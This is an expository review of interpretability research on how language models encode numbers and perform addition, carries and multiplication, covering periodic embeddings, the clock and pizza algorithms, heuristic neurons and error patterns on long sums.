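Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Convergent Evolution* that a spike at period 10 does not necessarily mean a model has learned about last digits. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in recurrent language models (which read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory), and in older word embeddings such as GloVe. The same spikes appear even in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

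Fu and colleagues then asked whether a linear probe could read n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T, from the embedding of n. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A κ of 0 means classification is no better than chance, and 100% means it is perfect. The researchers trained several kinds of network, most with around 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The table below compares the transformer with two recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet (a recent design) and an LSTM (a design from 1997).

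| Source of the number vectors | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | κ for T = 2 | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | yes | about 0 | about 0 |
| Token frequencies alone | yes | about 0 | about 0 |

The LSTM even had a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer. Fu and colleagues explain this with a two-part theorem. First, if the vectors have no power at period T or its harmonics, the average vector is the same for every remainder after division by T, so a probe that separates averages can't beat chance. (They state this for all linear probes, which is slightly too strong. If all even numbers sat at 0 and the odd ones were split evenly between −1 and +1, the averages would match, but a cut at 0.5 would classify 75% of the numbers correctly.) Second, a spike can be as large as you like while every linear classifier stays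 as close to chance as you like.

The proof of the second part places each number on a line, at

e(n) = A × (n mod T) + B × ⌊n/T⌋

where ⌊n/T⌋ is the number of whole times T goes into n. Take T = 10 and A = 5, for the numbers 0 to 999. If B is 0.03, all the numbers that end in 4 lie between 20 and 23, those that end in 5 lie between 25 and 28, and a classifier can separate them perfectly. If B is 50, then 14 is at 70, 15 is at 75 and 24 is at 120, so the numbers lie in their usual order and the last digits run from 0 to 9 again and again. A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten stretches, and gets at most 10.9% right. The spike at period 10 is equally large in both cases, because it depends on A alone.

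A spike means that the averages for different last digits are far apart, but it doesn't measure how widely the numbers with each last digit scatter around their average. In the LSTM, that scatter was much larger than the differences between the averages.

### What makes the digits decodable

To find out which parts of the training data matter, Fu and colleagues changed what the transformer could learn from and measured κ for the last digit:

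| Change | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2% |
| Context cut to 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0% |
| No number can interact with another | 45.0% |
| Context cut to 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped for sequences from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number redrawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

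The spikes remained after every change, including the last, so token frequencies are enough to produce them. Digits are decodable only with information about what appears around each number. A large part of that information comes from the surrounding words, and other numbers and a longer context add more.

Architecture also mattered. Mamba-2, another recent recurrent design, scored about as well as Gated DeltaNet. Making the LSTM shallower did not help, but adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised its score for the last digit from chance to 39%. The choice of optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, had a smaller effect that depended on the architecture. The transformer reached 85.4% with the optimiser Muon and 72.1% with the more common AdamW, but Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW.

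Models can learn decodable digits from ordinary text or from training on addition alone. With addition alone, the tokeniser determines whether they do. Fu and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokeniser splits into chunks of three. If two chunks are 700 and 600, the model has to output 300 and carry 1. Every output chunk is therefore a sum modulo 1000, and since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1000, tracking remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 helps the model. With both optimisers, κ was nearly perfect for all three remainders.

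When every number and sum fitted into a single token, so that no sum had to wrap around, the spectrum varied with the optimiser and random seed, and κ stayed near chance. In one of these runs the model still learned to add pairs it had not seen, so decodable remainders in the embeddings aren't necessary for addition either.

The periods also depend on the number base. Training on six-digit addition in base 15 produced decodable remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15, while training in base 16 produced none. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15, unlike 16, split into factors with no common divisor, which lets a model break the problem into smaller independent ones.

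### From a periodic code to a mechanism

A periodic spectrum alone is not evidence that a model has an arithmetic mechanism, because text statistics can produce such a spectrum without any computation. For example, how often the names of two months occur together depends roughly only on how far apart the months are in the yearly cycle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that when words on a cycle follow this pattern, simple word embeddings arrange them in sine and cosine waves.

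Large language models can still have usable digit codes. Fu and colleagues tested eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, and κ was at least 98% for periods 2, 5 and 10 in all of them. But being able to decode a digit doesn't show that the model uses the code. In Cacioli's experiments, pushing activations along the direction for size had a specific effect on comparisons in early layers, where the geometry was weakest, and little in later layers, where it was strongest.

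Models don't always need a clear sinusoidal pattern in their number embeddings to add accurately. The embeddings in OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters show little of this pattern, yet Kadlčík and colleagues measured an error rate of only 0.05% on its additions. They found better evidence that a Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters uses the pattern. Their probe decoded four numbers incorrectly, and when they adjusted those four embeddings to fit the general pattern, the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

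Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested how often the different kinds of evidence agree. They used the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark and examined quantities such as digits and carries at the final "=" of additions and multiplications. For each quantity, they tested whether it could be decoded, whether its vectors formed a specific shape, whether that shape belonged to the quantity itself, and whether disrupting it changed the answer. A shape that seems to belong to one quantity may come from another, because arithmetic quantities depend on one another. For example, the last digit of 23 × 17 comes from 3 × 7 = 21, so an apparent circle for the last digit may be a by-product of a code for 21.

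89% of the cases were decodable before the activations were adjusted. Kumar and colleagues could judge which quantity the shape came from in 1,330 cases. In 81% of these, it came from a related quantity. Only 46 of the 1,330 passed all four tests, though the thresholds were strict, so the true count is probably higher. The best-supported shapes were refinements of the helix, such as one whose radius changes with the number.

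## How a model adds two numbers in a single pass

In a prompt such as "3+4=", the two numbers enter the network at separate positions, and the answer has to appear at a third, the "=". Researchers largely agree on how the numbers reach that position but disagree about how the model then combines them.

### From the operands to the last token

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced the route in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They took pairs of questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" that differed only in the numbers. They patched the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time, at one position, and measured how far the probabilities of the two answers moved. Three places stood out:

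1. the first MLP layer, at the positions of the operands (the numbers to be added);
2. attention in layers 11 to 18, at the last position;
3. MLP layers around layer 20, also at the last position.

Information about the operator followed much the same route.

Attention seems to carry the operands, and the late MLP layers seem to produce the answer. To test whether the late MLP layers pass on the operands or supply the answer, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping information about the operands between these questions should still disturb the model, but swapping information about the answer should change nothing. With these pairs, the late MLP layers' share of the total MLP effect fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, while the effect of attention stayed in the same layers.

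Stolfo and colleagues also tested a task that requires a number but no arithmetic. The model read how many objects of each of two kinds Paul has, then had to give the number for one kind. Here the late MLP layers accounted for only 8.7% of the effect. The researchers also compared the 400 dimensions of layer 19's MLP output that most influenced each task. Sums written in digits and sums written in words shared 50% of these dimensions. Sums and number retrieval shared only 22–23%, where chance would give about 10%. This is early evidence that adding numbers and retrieving one from the prompt use different parts of the late layers.

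Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, distinguished the stages of addition in GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters and 44 layers. They used early decoding, which converts vectors from earlier layers into logits as if they came from the last layer. For prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =", number tokens began to gain probability around layer 9. After certain attention layers, most of the probability was on numbers, and the top token was sometimes one of the operands. The correct answer appeared only around layers 35 to 40, though it could appear as early as layer 26 for sums below 100.

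In 64% of cases, only one of the two operands ever became the top token. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model treats that number as the argument of a function and gradually transforms the other operand into the result. They infer that the other operand is present in a form that early decoding can't show. This inference is plausible even if their function account is wrong, since a periodic code for 136 need not resemble the vector that makes the model output "136".

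The model needs surprisingly little of this traffic. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, cut down the 32-layer Llama-3 8B in three stages:

1. Through layers 0 to 14, they kept information from passing between numbers. They replaced the vector at each position with its average over many sums that had the same token there. The vector at "42" could still encode 42, and the fact that it was part of a sum, but nothing about the other numbers.
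2. In layers 15 and 16, they let the last position read from all the others.
3. From layer 17 on, every position could attend only to itself and to the marker at the start of the text.

The reduced model correctly answered 99.5% of the three-number sums that the full model got right, and 85.4% of the two-number sums. Only a few heads in layers 15 and 16 mattered. Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of the 64 heads in those layers, and the model kept 95.5% accuracy on three-number sums. Three of the important heads each attended to a different number. GPT-J and a Pythia model needed seven or eight layers of transfer, and their reduced versions still reproduced only 62–65% of correct additions.

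In *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) also found that a few heads matter far more than the rest. They disabled each of the 1,024 heads in the original Llama 7B in turn, and for 976 of them, average arithmetic accuracy fell by no more than 2 points. Disabling one head in layer 17 lowered accuracy on two-digit addition from 96.8% to 42.9%.

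### The clock algorithm

Once the codes for both numbers have reached the last position, the model has to combine them. If the codes are points on circles, the clock algorithm combines them by adding their angles, since adding the cosines and sines of the two numbers doesn't give the cosine and sine of their sum.

Take 7 + 5 modulo 10, which is 2. On a circle with period 10, each step is 36°. So 7 is at α = 252°, with cosine −0.31 and sine −0.95, and 5 is at β = 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The angle-addition identities are

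cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Inserting the numbers gives

cos(α + β) = (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31

sin(α + β) = (−0.95)(−1) + (−0.31)(0) = 0.95

The angles add up to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°. A full turn ends where it started, so the sum lands at 72°, the position of 2.

The model then has to turn this point into a score for each possible answer c, which has the angle γ = 36° × c:

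score(c) = cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ

Since cos γ and sin γ are fixed for each answer, this is a weighted sum of two values the network has already computed. The score is 1 for the correct answer, 2, but still 0.81 for the digits 1 and 3. A second circle, with steps of 108° instead of 36°, widens the gap. The correct answer's two scores then add up to 2, and no other digit's total is more than 0.5.

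*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found this algorithm in small transformers trained only on modular addition. The main model studied had one layer and learned to add modulo 113 from 30% of all pairs. It first memorised those pairs and began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

By then it relied on five circles with different step sizes. For each circle, Nanda and colleagues found two directions in the MLP activations that closely followed the cosine and sine of the summed angle, which explained 93–98% of the variation along them. A weighted sum of cos(α + β − γ) over the five circles explained 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing the five circles' frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

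### The pizza algorithm

The identities require multiplying a value that depends on one number by a value that depends on the other. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the values it reads by weights that also depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, with either standard attention or constant attention weights. Both kinds arranged the numbers in circles, but only the one with standard attention behaved like a clock.

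The other network used what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm, which starts by averaging the two points to get their midpoint. For 7 and 5 in the example above, the midpoint is (−0.65, −0.48), which lies inside the circle at 216°, half of 432°. The midpoints for 8 + 4 and 6 + 6 are in the same direction, and the midpoint for 1 + 1 is in the opposite direction, at 36°. All pairs whose sum ends in 2 therefore have midpoints on one straight line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the areas around these lines look like slices of pizza. The network must find the line closest to the midpoint. This requires something like an absolute value, which MLP layers can compute easily.

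The resulting score has an extra factor:

pizza score(c) = |cos((α − β)/2)| × cos(α + β − γ)

This factor is 0.81 for 7 + 5 but zero for 7 + 2, because the points for 7 and 2 are on opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 1 is also the centre, so this circle alone doesn't distinguish an answer of 9 from an answer of 7. The network needs other circles, where the points in each pair are not opposite each other. With one circle left in place, the constant-attention network answered 32.8% of problems correctly, and with three it answered 91.4%.

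Because of the extra factor, the logit of the correct answer in a pizza network should depend on the difference between the two inputs, and in the constant-attention network it did. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. As they varied the network's width and attention strength, they saw sharp switches between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel. Finding numbers on circles inside a model therefore doesn't establish which algorithm the model uses.

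### Clock-like addition in pretrained models

Ordinary sums don't wrap round at a fixed number, but a model can still compute most of the answer using circles with periods such as 10 and 100. Zhou and colleagues found waves in the final logits of their fine-tuned GPT-2-XL and in the outputs of its attention and MLP layers, and showed that the model's predictions depend on these waves.

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that pretrained models run the clock algorithm on the number helix. In GPT-J they describe four steps:

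1. The positions of a and b each hold the helix for that number.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for a + b.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

They tested the third step by replacing the vector at the last position with one calculated from the helix for a + b. At some layers, the helix's nine terms preserved the answer better than the 27 dimensions with the most variation did. They also sorted the 20 most influential attention heads by role. Eleven carried the operands, five wrote the answer to the logits, and four did some of both.

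GPT-J completed 80% of the prompts when all but 1% of its neurons were fixed at their average values. The inputs to the remaining neurons varied periodically with a, b and a + b, mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these inputs with waves fitted to them, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance.

These experiments don't show how the MLP layers turn the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the angle-addition identities, but they could not isolate that calculation. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama-3.1 than in the other two models. They suggest this may be because Llama's MLP layers have a different design.

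### Neurons for ranges, remainders and particular answers

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, describes addition in pretrained models as a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. In this account, many neurons each respond to a simple property of the operands or the answer, and each makes a set of compatible answers more likely. For 27 + 15, one neuron might promote numbers between 40 and 50 and another numbers that end in 2. Together they favor 42, though neither identifies it alone. The heuristics involve ranges, remainders, digit patterns and whether the two operands are identical. For example, a neuron in layer 30 promotes "5", "05" and "005", and Nikankin and colleagues classify it as responding to answers from 4 to 6 and to the digit pattern 005.

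Yu and Ananiadou found similar neurons in Llama 7B. On "3+5=", the most important neuron, in layer 28, promotes "8", "eight", "VIII" and the words for eight in other languages. Disabling the influential head in layer 17 reduced this neuron's activation from 6.21 to 0.95. For each one-digit sum or subtraction, they identified the 99 most important neurons. Disabling those neurons reduced the model's accuracy to zero, while disabling all the other MLP neurons from layer 17 upwards lowered it by only 3.9%. Yu and Ananiadou conclude that the model has memorised one-digit arithmetic. But they chose the neurons by how much each one raised the probability of the answer, so they were bound to find neurons that promote "8", and finding them doesn't show how the model arrives at 8.

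Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found that it adds two numbers through two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit. The last-digit path works like a lookup table. One of its entries becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. For 36 + 59, if the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, only 95 fits.

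### The same sum in symbols, words and code

If heuristic neurons do the arithmetic, the same neurons should do it however the problem is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, using three Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as word problems, and for each format ranked the neurons by their effect on the answer. The rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer.

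They then kept only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers and set the rest to their average values. For addition and subtraction, a few hundred neurons per layer were enough to restore nearly full performance in all three formats. Disabling the shared neurons quickly degraded performance, while disabling the same number of random ones had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from the use of a different circuit. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because some of the copied neurons are in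 the last layers, where the successful run has already worked out the answer. Copying them may simply have delivered that answer. The result does show that the late layers represent the answer in much the same way in all three formats.

The shared neurons mattered in all three formats, but they did not always play the same role. Naganna and colleagues labelled each one in Llama-3 8B separately for each format, using the categories from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Only 53.9% of the addition neurons got exactly the same labels in all three. Many of the mismatches were partial, since a neuron can have several labels, and the average overlap between a neuron's labels in two formats was 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

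This sharing may be consistent with the results of Mamidanna and colleagues, whose reduced version of Llama-3 8B worked on "The sum of A and B is" but failed on almost every word problem and Python program. Naganna and colleagues left attention and the first 16 layers intact. Both results make sense if a word problem needs more preparation than a plain sum, and the late neurons then do the same job for both.

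### Six months after August

The clearest evidence that a model reuses its mechanism for addition comes from questions that don't look like sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours. When the interval was no longer than one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours.

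To find the month eight months after June, Llama-3.1 adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and only later converts 14 into February. It does this even though language models arrange the months in a circle, which would make counting around a twelve-position clock a natural method.

Feucht and colleagues first looked for the place where the two inputs combine. For each task, they trained a method to find at most 16 directions in the residual stream that carried one piece of information. They tested whether swapping only those directions between two prompts had the predicted effect. For example, moving the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. At the last position, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, the success rate for the month fell by about 80 percentage points,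 while swaps of the answer began to work. Ordinary addition showed the same change at the same layer. The circle of months was present at the position of "August" all along, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

They then patched between the two kinds of task:

- **From sums to months.** Patching from "6+8=" into any question about months should produce February. For months, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself. The success rate was at least 40% in all three cyclic tasks.
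- **From months to sums.** Patching from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum should produce 14. Across the month prompts, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. It never answered with a month.

In the second experiment, patching also produced different numbers for sums that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15, which both correspond to March, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a position in the year. For questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching still produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. Many of the errors therefore arise when the model converts the number into a month.

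The answers that were too large by 100 make sense if the model represents the number as points on circles. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 at layer 18. All of these periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 land on the same point of every circle. The researchers suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds for months, because the sums are always small. When the patch moves this representation into an ordinary sum, the representation fits 114 as well as 14.

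To test whether the circles affect the answer, the researchers trained probes to find the circles in ordinary addition, then used the same directions to steer the model on the other tasks. For "four months after March", the sum is 7. They moved the point on each circle to the angle for 6, which should change the answer from July to June. Across all the tasks, these moves shifted probability towards the intended answers, but only when the researchers also pushed the points out to ten times their normal distance from the centre. They acknowledge that the circles alone may not fully control the later layers. A push this strong also takes the model far from its normal states, so the patching results are better evidence for the shared sum.

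Finally, they looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write the sum. They found 28 for ordinary addition, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. The neurons they found for months, weekdays and hours were all among these 28, except one for hours. Setting the 28 to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Disabling all the other neurons in the layer's MLP instead lowered it only to 86%. Most of that drop came from errors on sums of two large numbers, so the set is probably missing some neurons with long periods.

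The 28 neurons fall into groups, each with its own period. Each neuron adds a vector that points in a fixed direction on its group's circle, and the vector is longer when the neuron is more active. For "four hours after 18:00", the vectors in each group sum to one that points to the position of 22. Two of the neurons handle parity. Disabling only those two shifted the model's probability from the correct month to the months on either side of it.

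The model reuses the same neurons to do the same job in different tasks. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not work out how it converts 14 into February.

### Waves or heuristics?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier research into two camps, one that attributes addition to an algorithm and one that attributes it to heuristics. The line between them is less sharp than it looks, because any rule about a remainder is also a sum of waves. For a whole number n, let θ = 36° × (n − 5). Then a neuron that is active only when n ends in 5 follows

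0.1 + 0.2 cos θ + 0.2 cos 2θ + 0.2 cos 3θ + 0.2 cos 4θ + 0.1 cos 5θ

which equals 1 if n ends in 5 and 0 otherwise. A range can also look like part of a slow wave. With a period of 100, a neuron that is active only near the top of the wave responds to a single stretch of the numbers from 0 to 99. Many of the heuristics are of these kinds. When Naganna and colleagues labelled the shared addition neurons on symbolic prompts, they gave 808 labels for a digit pattern in the answer, 596 for its remainder and 387 for its range.

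One of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues describe fits both accounts. In Llama's MLP layers, each neuron computes two values from its input and multiplies them. In the hours task, one of this neuron's values is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is high when the interval is one more than a multiple of 5. This resembles an entry in Haiku's lookup table. It is also a product of two functions with the same period, one for each number, as the angle-addition identities require. In the cyclic tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs this way, with one value depending on each number. In ordinary addition none of them do, and both values depend on both numbers.

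A neuron's output is more informative than the timing of its activity. A sharp detector for numbers that end in 5 would have to write to several circles to pass on everything it detects. Feucht and colleagues found that each neuron they studied writes mainly to the circle whose period matches its own activity, so waves describe these layer 18 neurons better than sharp detectors do. The neurons that promote "8" or "5" are in much later layers, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J converts the finished sum into an answer. Both accounts could therefore be right about different stages, with periodic neurons building the sum and more specific ones turning it into a token.

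This wouldn't settle whether the periodic neurons use the clock algorithm, because the pizza algorithm and a lookup table for last digits can use the same circles and give the same answers. To tell the three apart, researchers would have to show how the neurons' outputs combine for different pairs of numbers with the same sum, such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

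## Carries, multiplication and expressions with several operations

A circle with period 10 gives the last digit of 7 + 5 but doesn't record that the sum went past 10. Whether the clock or the heuristic account is right, a model adding longer numbers also has to compute the carry from each column of digits to the column on its left.

People add long numbers from the right, so they know each carry before they need it. A language model writes its answer from the left, even though the first digit can depend on a carry that starts in the last column. For example, a model that writes one digit per token has to start the answer to 147 + 255 = 402 with the 4, although the hundreds add up to only 3. The missing 1 is carried from the tens, which add up to 9 and produce a carry only because 1 is carried into them from the units.

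Writing the units first would make addition with carries much easier, because the model could work out each carry from the column it had just written. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) gives the hardest case as an example, where two digits add up to 9. If the answer digit below them is 0, a carry came in and another goes out, and if it is 9, there was no carry.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models use only the next column to predict a carry. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so they produce a carry whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, and on this account the model guesses. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which both write numbers one digit at a time, behaved much as proposed, often getting the first digit wrong when the tens added up to 9 and rarely otherwise. While the models were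 producing the first digit, probes could recover the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this heuristic would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6–98.0% they measured. But they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so guessing in those cases would give an overall accuracy of about 95%. Three of the four measured accuracies are above 97%, which suggests that the models also get a little information from the units digits.

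### A carry as a number rounded down

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that a model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. For any column,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds, this gives

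Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51

so the carry is 1. The hundreds themselves add up to 5, and the first digit of the answer is 6.

In their noisy quantisation model, the language model's estimate of Φ contains a random error, normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The carry is wrong if the error pushes the estimate past a whole number, which happens with probability

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

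Here δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Suppose σ is 0.05. At Φ = 1.51, the nearest whole number is almost ten standard deviations away, so an error is practically impossible. At Φ = 1.98, the model would carry 2 instead of 1 about 34% of the time.

Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters that writes one digit per token. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and stopped each answer at the first wrong digit, so that one mistake couldn't cause the next. Errors were frequent when Φ was close to 1 or 2 and rare around 1.5. The noise model explained 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors, with σ at about 0.05. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. σ rose to 0.12 with four numbers to add and to 0.25 with five. The first and last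 digits of the answer did not follow the pattern.

Errors near whole numbers don't by themselves show that the model estimates Φ, because looking only one column ahead also produces them. (For the hundreds digit, Φ is 1.02 in 147 + 255, which is near a whole number, and 1.40 in 147 + 293, which isn't.) The two accounts differ on sums such as 140 + 250 and 147 + 252. The tens add up to 9 in both, so a model that looks only one column ahead would have to guess whether to carry in both. With σ at 0.05, the noise model predicts an error rate of 2% for 140 + 250, where Φ is 0.90, and 42% for 147 + 252, where Φ is 0.99.

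### What Wen and colleagues found inside the model

Most of the evidence for a carry potential inside the model comes from projections and probes. Wen and colleagues projected the final layer's activations onto two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The points formed a cluster for each output digit, and within each cluster the points were grouped by the size of the incoming carry. Points whose column sums ended in the same digit formed a path from one cluster to the next, ordered by Φ. The errors lay mostly in the gaps between clusters. UMAP can distort distances, but the researchers found a similar ordering in the original 2,560 dimensions. Linear probes recovered the last digit of the column sum 98.6% of the time and the incoming carry 96.8% of the time.

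They also intervened on activations for column sums ending in 3. They took the direction from the average activation for a correct 4 (carry 1) to the average for a correct 5 (carry 2) and pushed individual activations along it. Two borderline mistakes changed to the right answer after pushes of about 0.1 and 0.3, while two secure answers changed only at about 0.5. This result is causal but weak evidence for the theory, because the push happens in the final layer, from states where the model answers 4 towards states where it answers 5. We would expect that to change the answer however the earlier layers had computed the carry.

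Finally, they used the probes to correct the model's answers:

1. One probe reads the last digit of the column sum, and another estimates Φ.
2. The method checks whether the model's digit fits that column sum and any carry allowed by a Φ within 0.1 of the estimate.
3. If it doesn't fit, the method replaces it with the digit that the two probes imply.

This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%, and the share of fully correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. The method overwrites the output and doesn't change the model's computation, so the gain shows only that the final activations contain usable information about the right digit, although Wen and colleagues describe the gain as causal validation. A probe trained to predict the right digit directly did almost as well in Qwen3-4B, and better in Qwen3-8B.

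A further test suggests that most of the method's errors come from the carry. In a version of the method without the 0.1 tolerance, giving it the true carry raised digit accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%. Giving it the true column sum raised accuracy only to 90.5%.

### Long sums in larger models

Commercial models make similar mistakes on much longer numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, February 2026) reports tests in which models were asked for just the answers to 100 random sums of two numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell substantially with length in every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

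Two kinds of mistake were especially common. In a misalignment, the model shifts one of the numbers before adding, as if 555555 + 123456 were 5555550 + 123456. In a borderline carry error, the model carries when a column's total, including any carry into it, is 9, or fails to carry when that total is 10. When adding two numbers, totals of 9 and 10 are exactly the cases where Φ lies between 0.9 and 1.1.

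| Model | Errors of these two kinds | More common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | borderline carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | misalignment |

Misalignments seem to depend on how the model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits them into groups of three digits from the left, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. Claude Opus 4.1 seems to use similar groups, and its most common shift was three places. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to use one token per digit, and its shifts were usually one place.

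The carry errors looked largely random. If a language model fails at each borderline carry independently with probability p, it gets a sum with n such carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Bie and colleagues tested sums with 15 borderline carries and found that this assumption predicted fairly well where the first carry error would occur, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Noise in a model's internal estimate of the carry would produce such errors. But they studied only the models' answers, and some of these models can reason before answering, so the errors may not come from a single pass.

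Newer models still lose accuracy on long numbers unless they reason first. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, August 2026) reports results for 44 kinds of numerical task, including addition. Accuracy fell from 76.6% on the shorter numbers to 40.2% on the longer ones for GPT-5.4, and from 82.2% to 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 scored 63.4% on the longer numbers with minimal reasoning and 85.0% with extended reasoning, which used 21 times as many tokens.

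### Why small transformers fail to learn multiplication

Multiplication gets harder with length much faster than addition does, because two n-digit numbers have n² pairs of digits to multiply. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), published in April, frontier models kept their accuracy above 50% up to eight-digit multiplication, smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits, and all of them failed at 15. In the June 2026 update of *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 (2025), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 problems right, up to nine digits by nine. In May 2025 no model had solved the nine-digit problem. Some models in that test worked in steps, so these scores don't measure what a model can do in one pass.

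Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied multiplication in a single pass with small transformers trained from scratch on pairs of four-digit numbers. All numbers were written units first, so the difficulty of starting with the leading digit did not arise. Number the digits of each operand from the right, starting at zero. The total for column k is then

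tₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

In long multiplication, tₖ is the sum of the digit products at position k plus the carry from the position to its right. The answer's digit at position k is the last digit of tₖ, and the carry to the next position is ⌊tₖ/10⌋. In 12 × 34, the units give 2 × 4 = 8. The tens give 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the model must write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds give 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth digit of the answer from the right depends on ten digit products.

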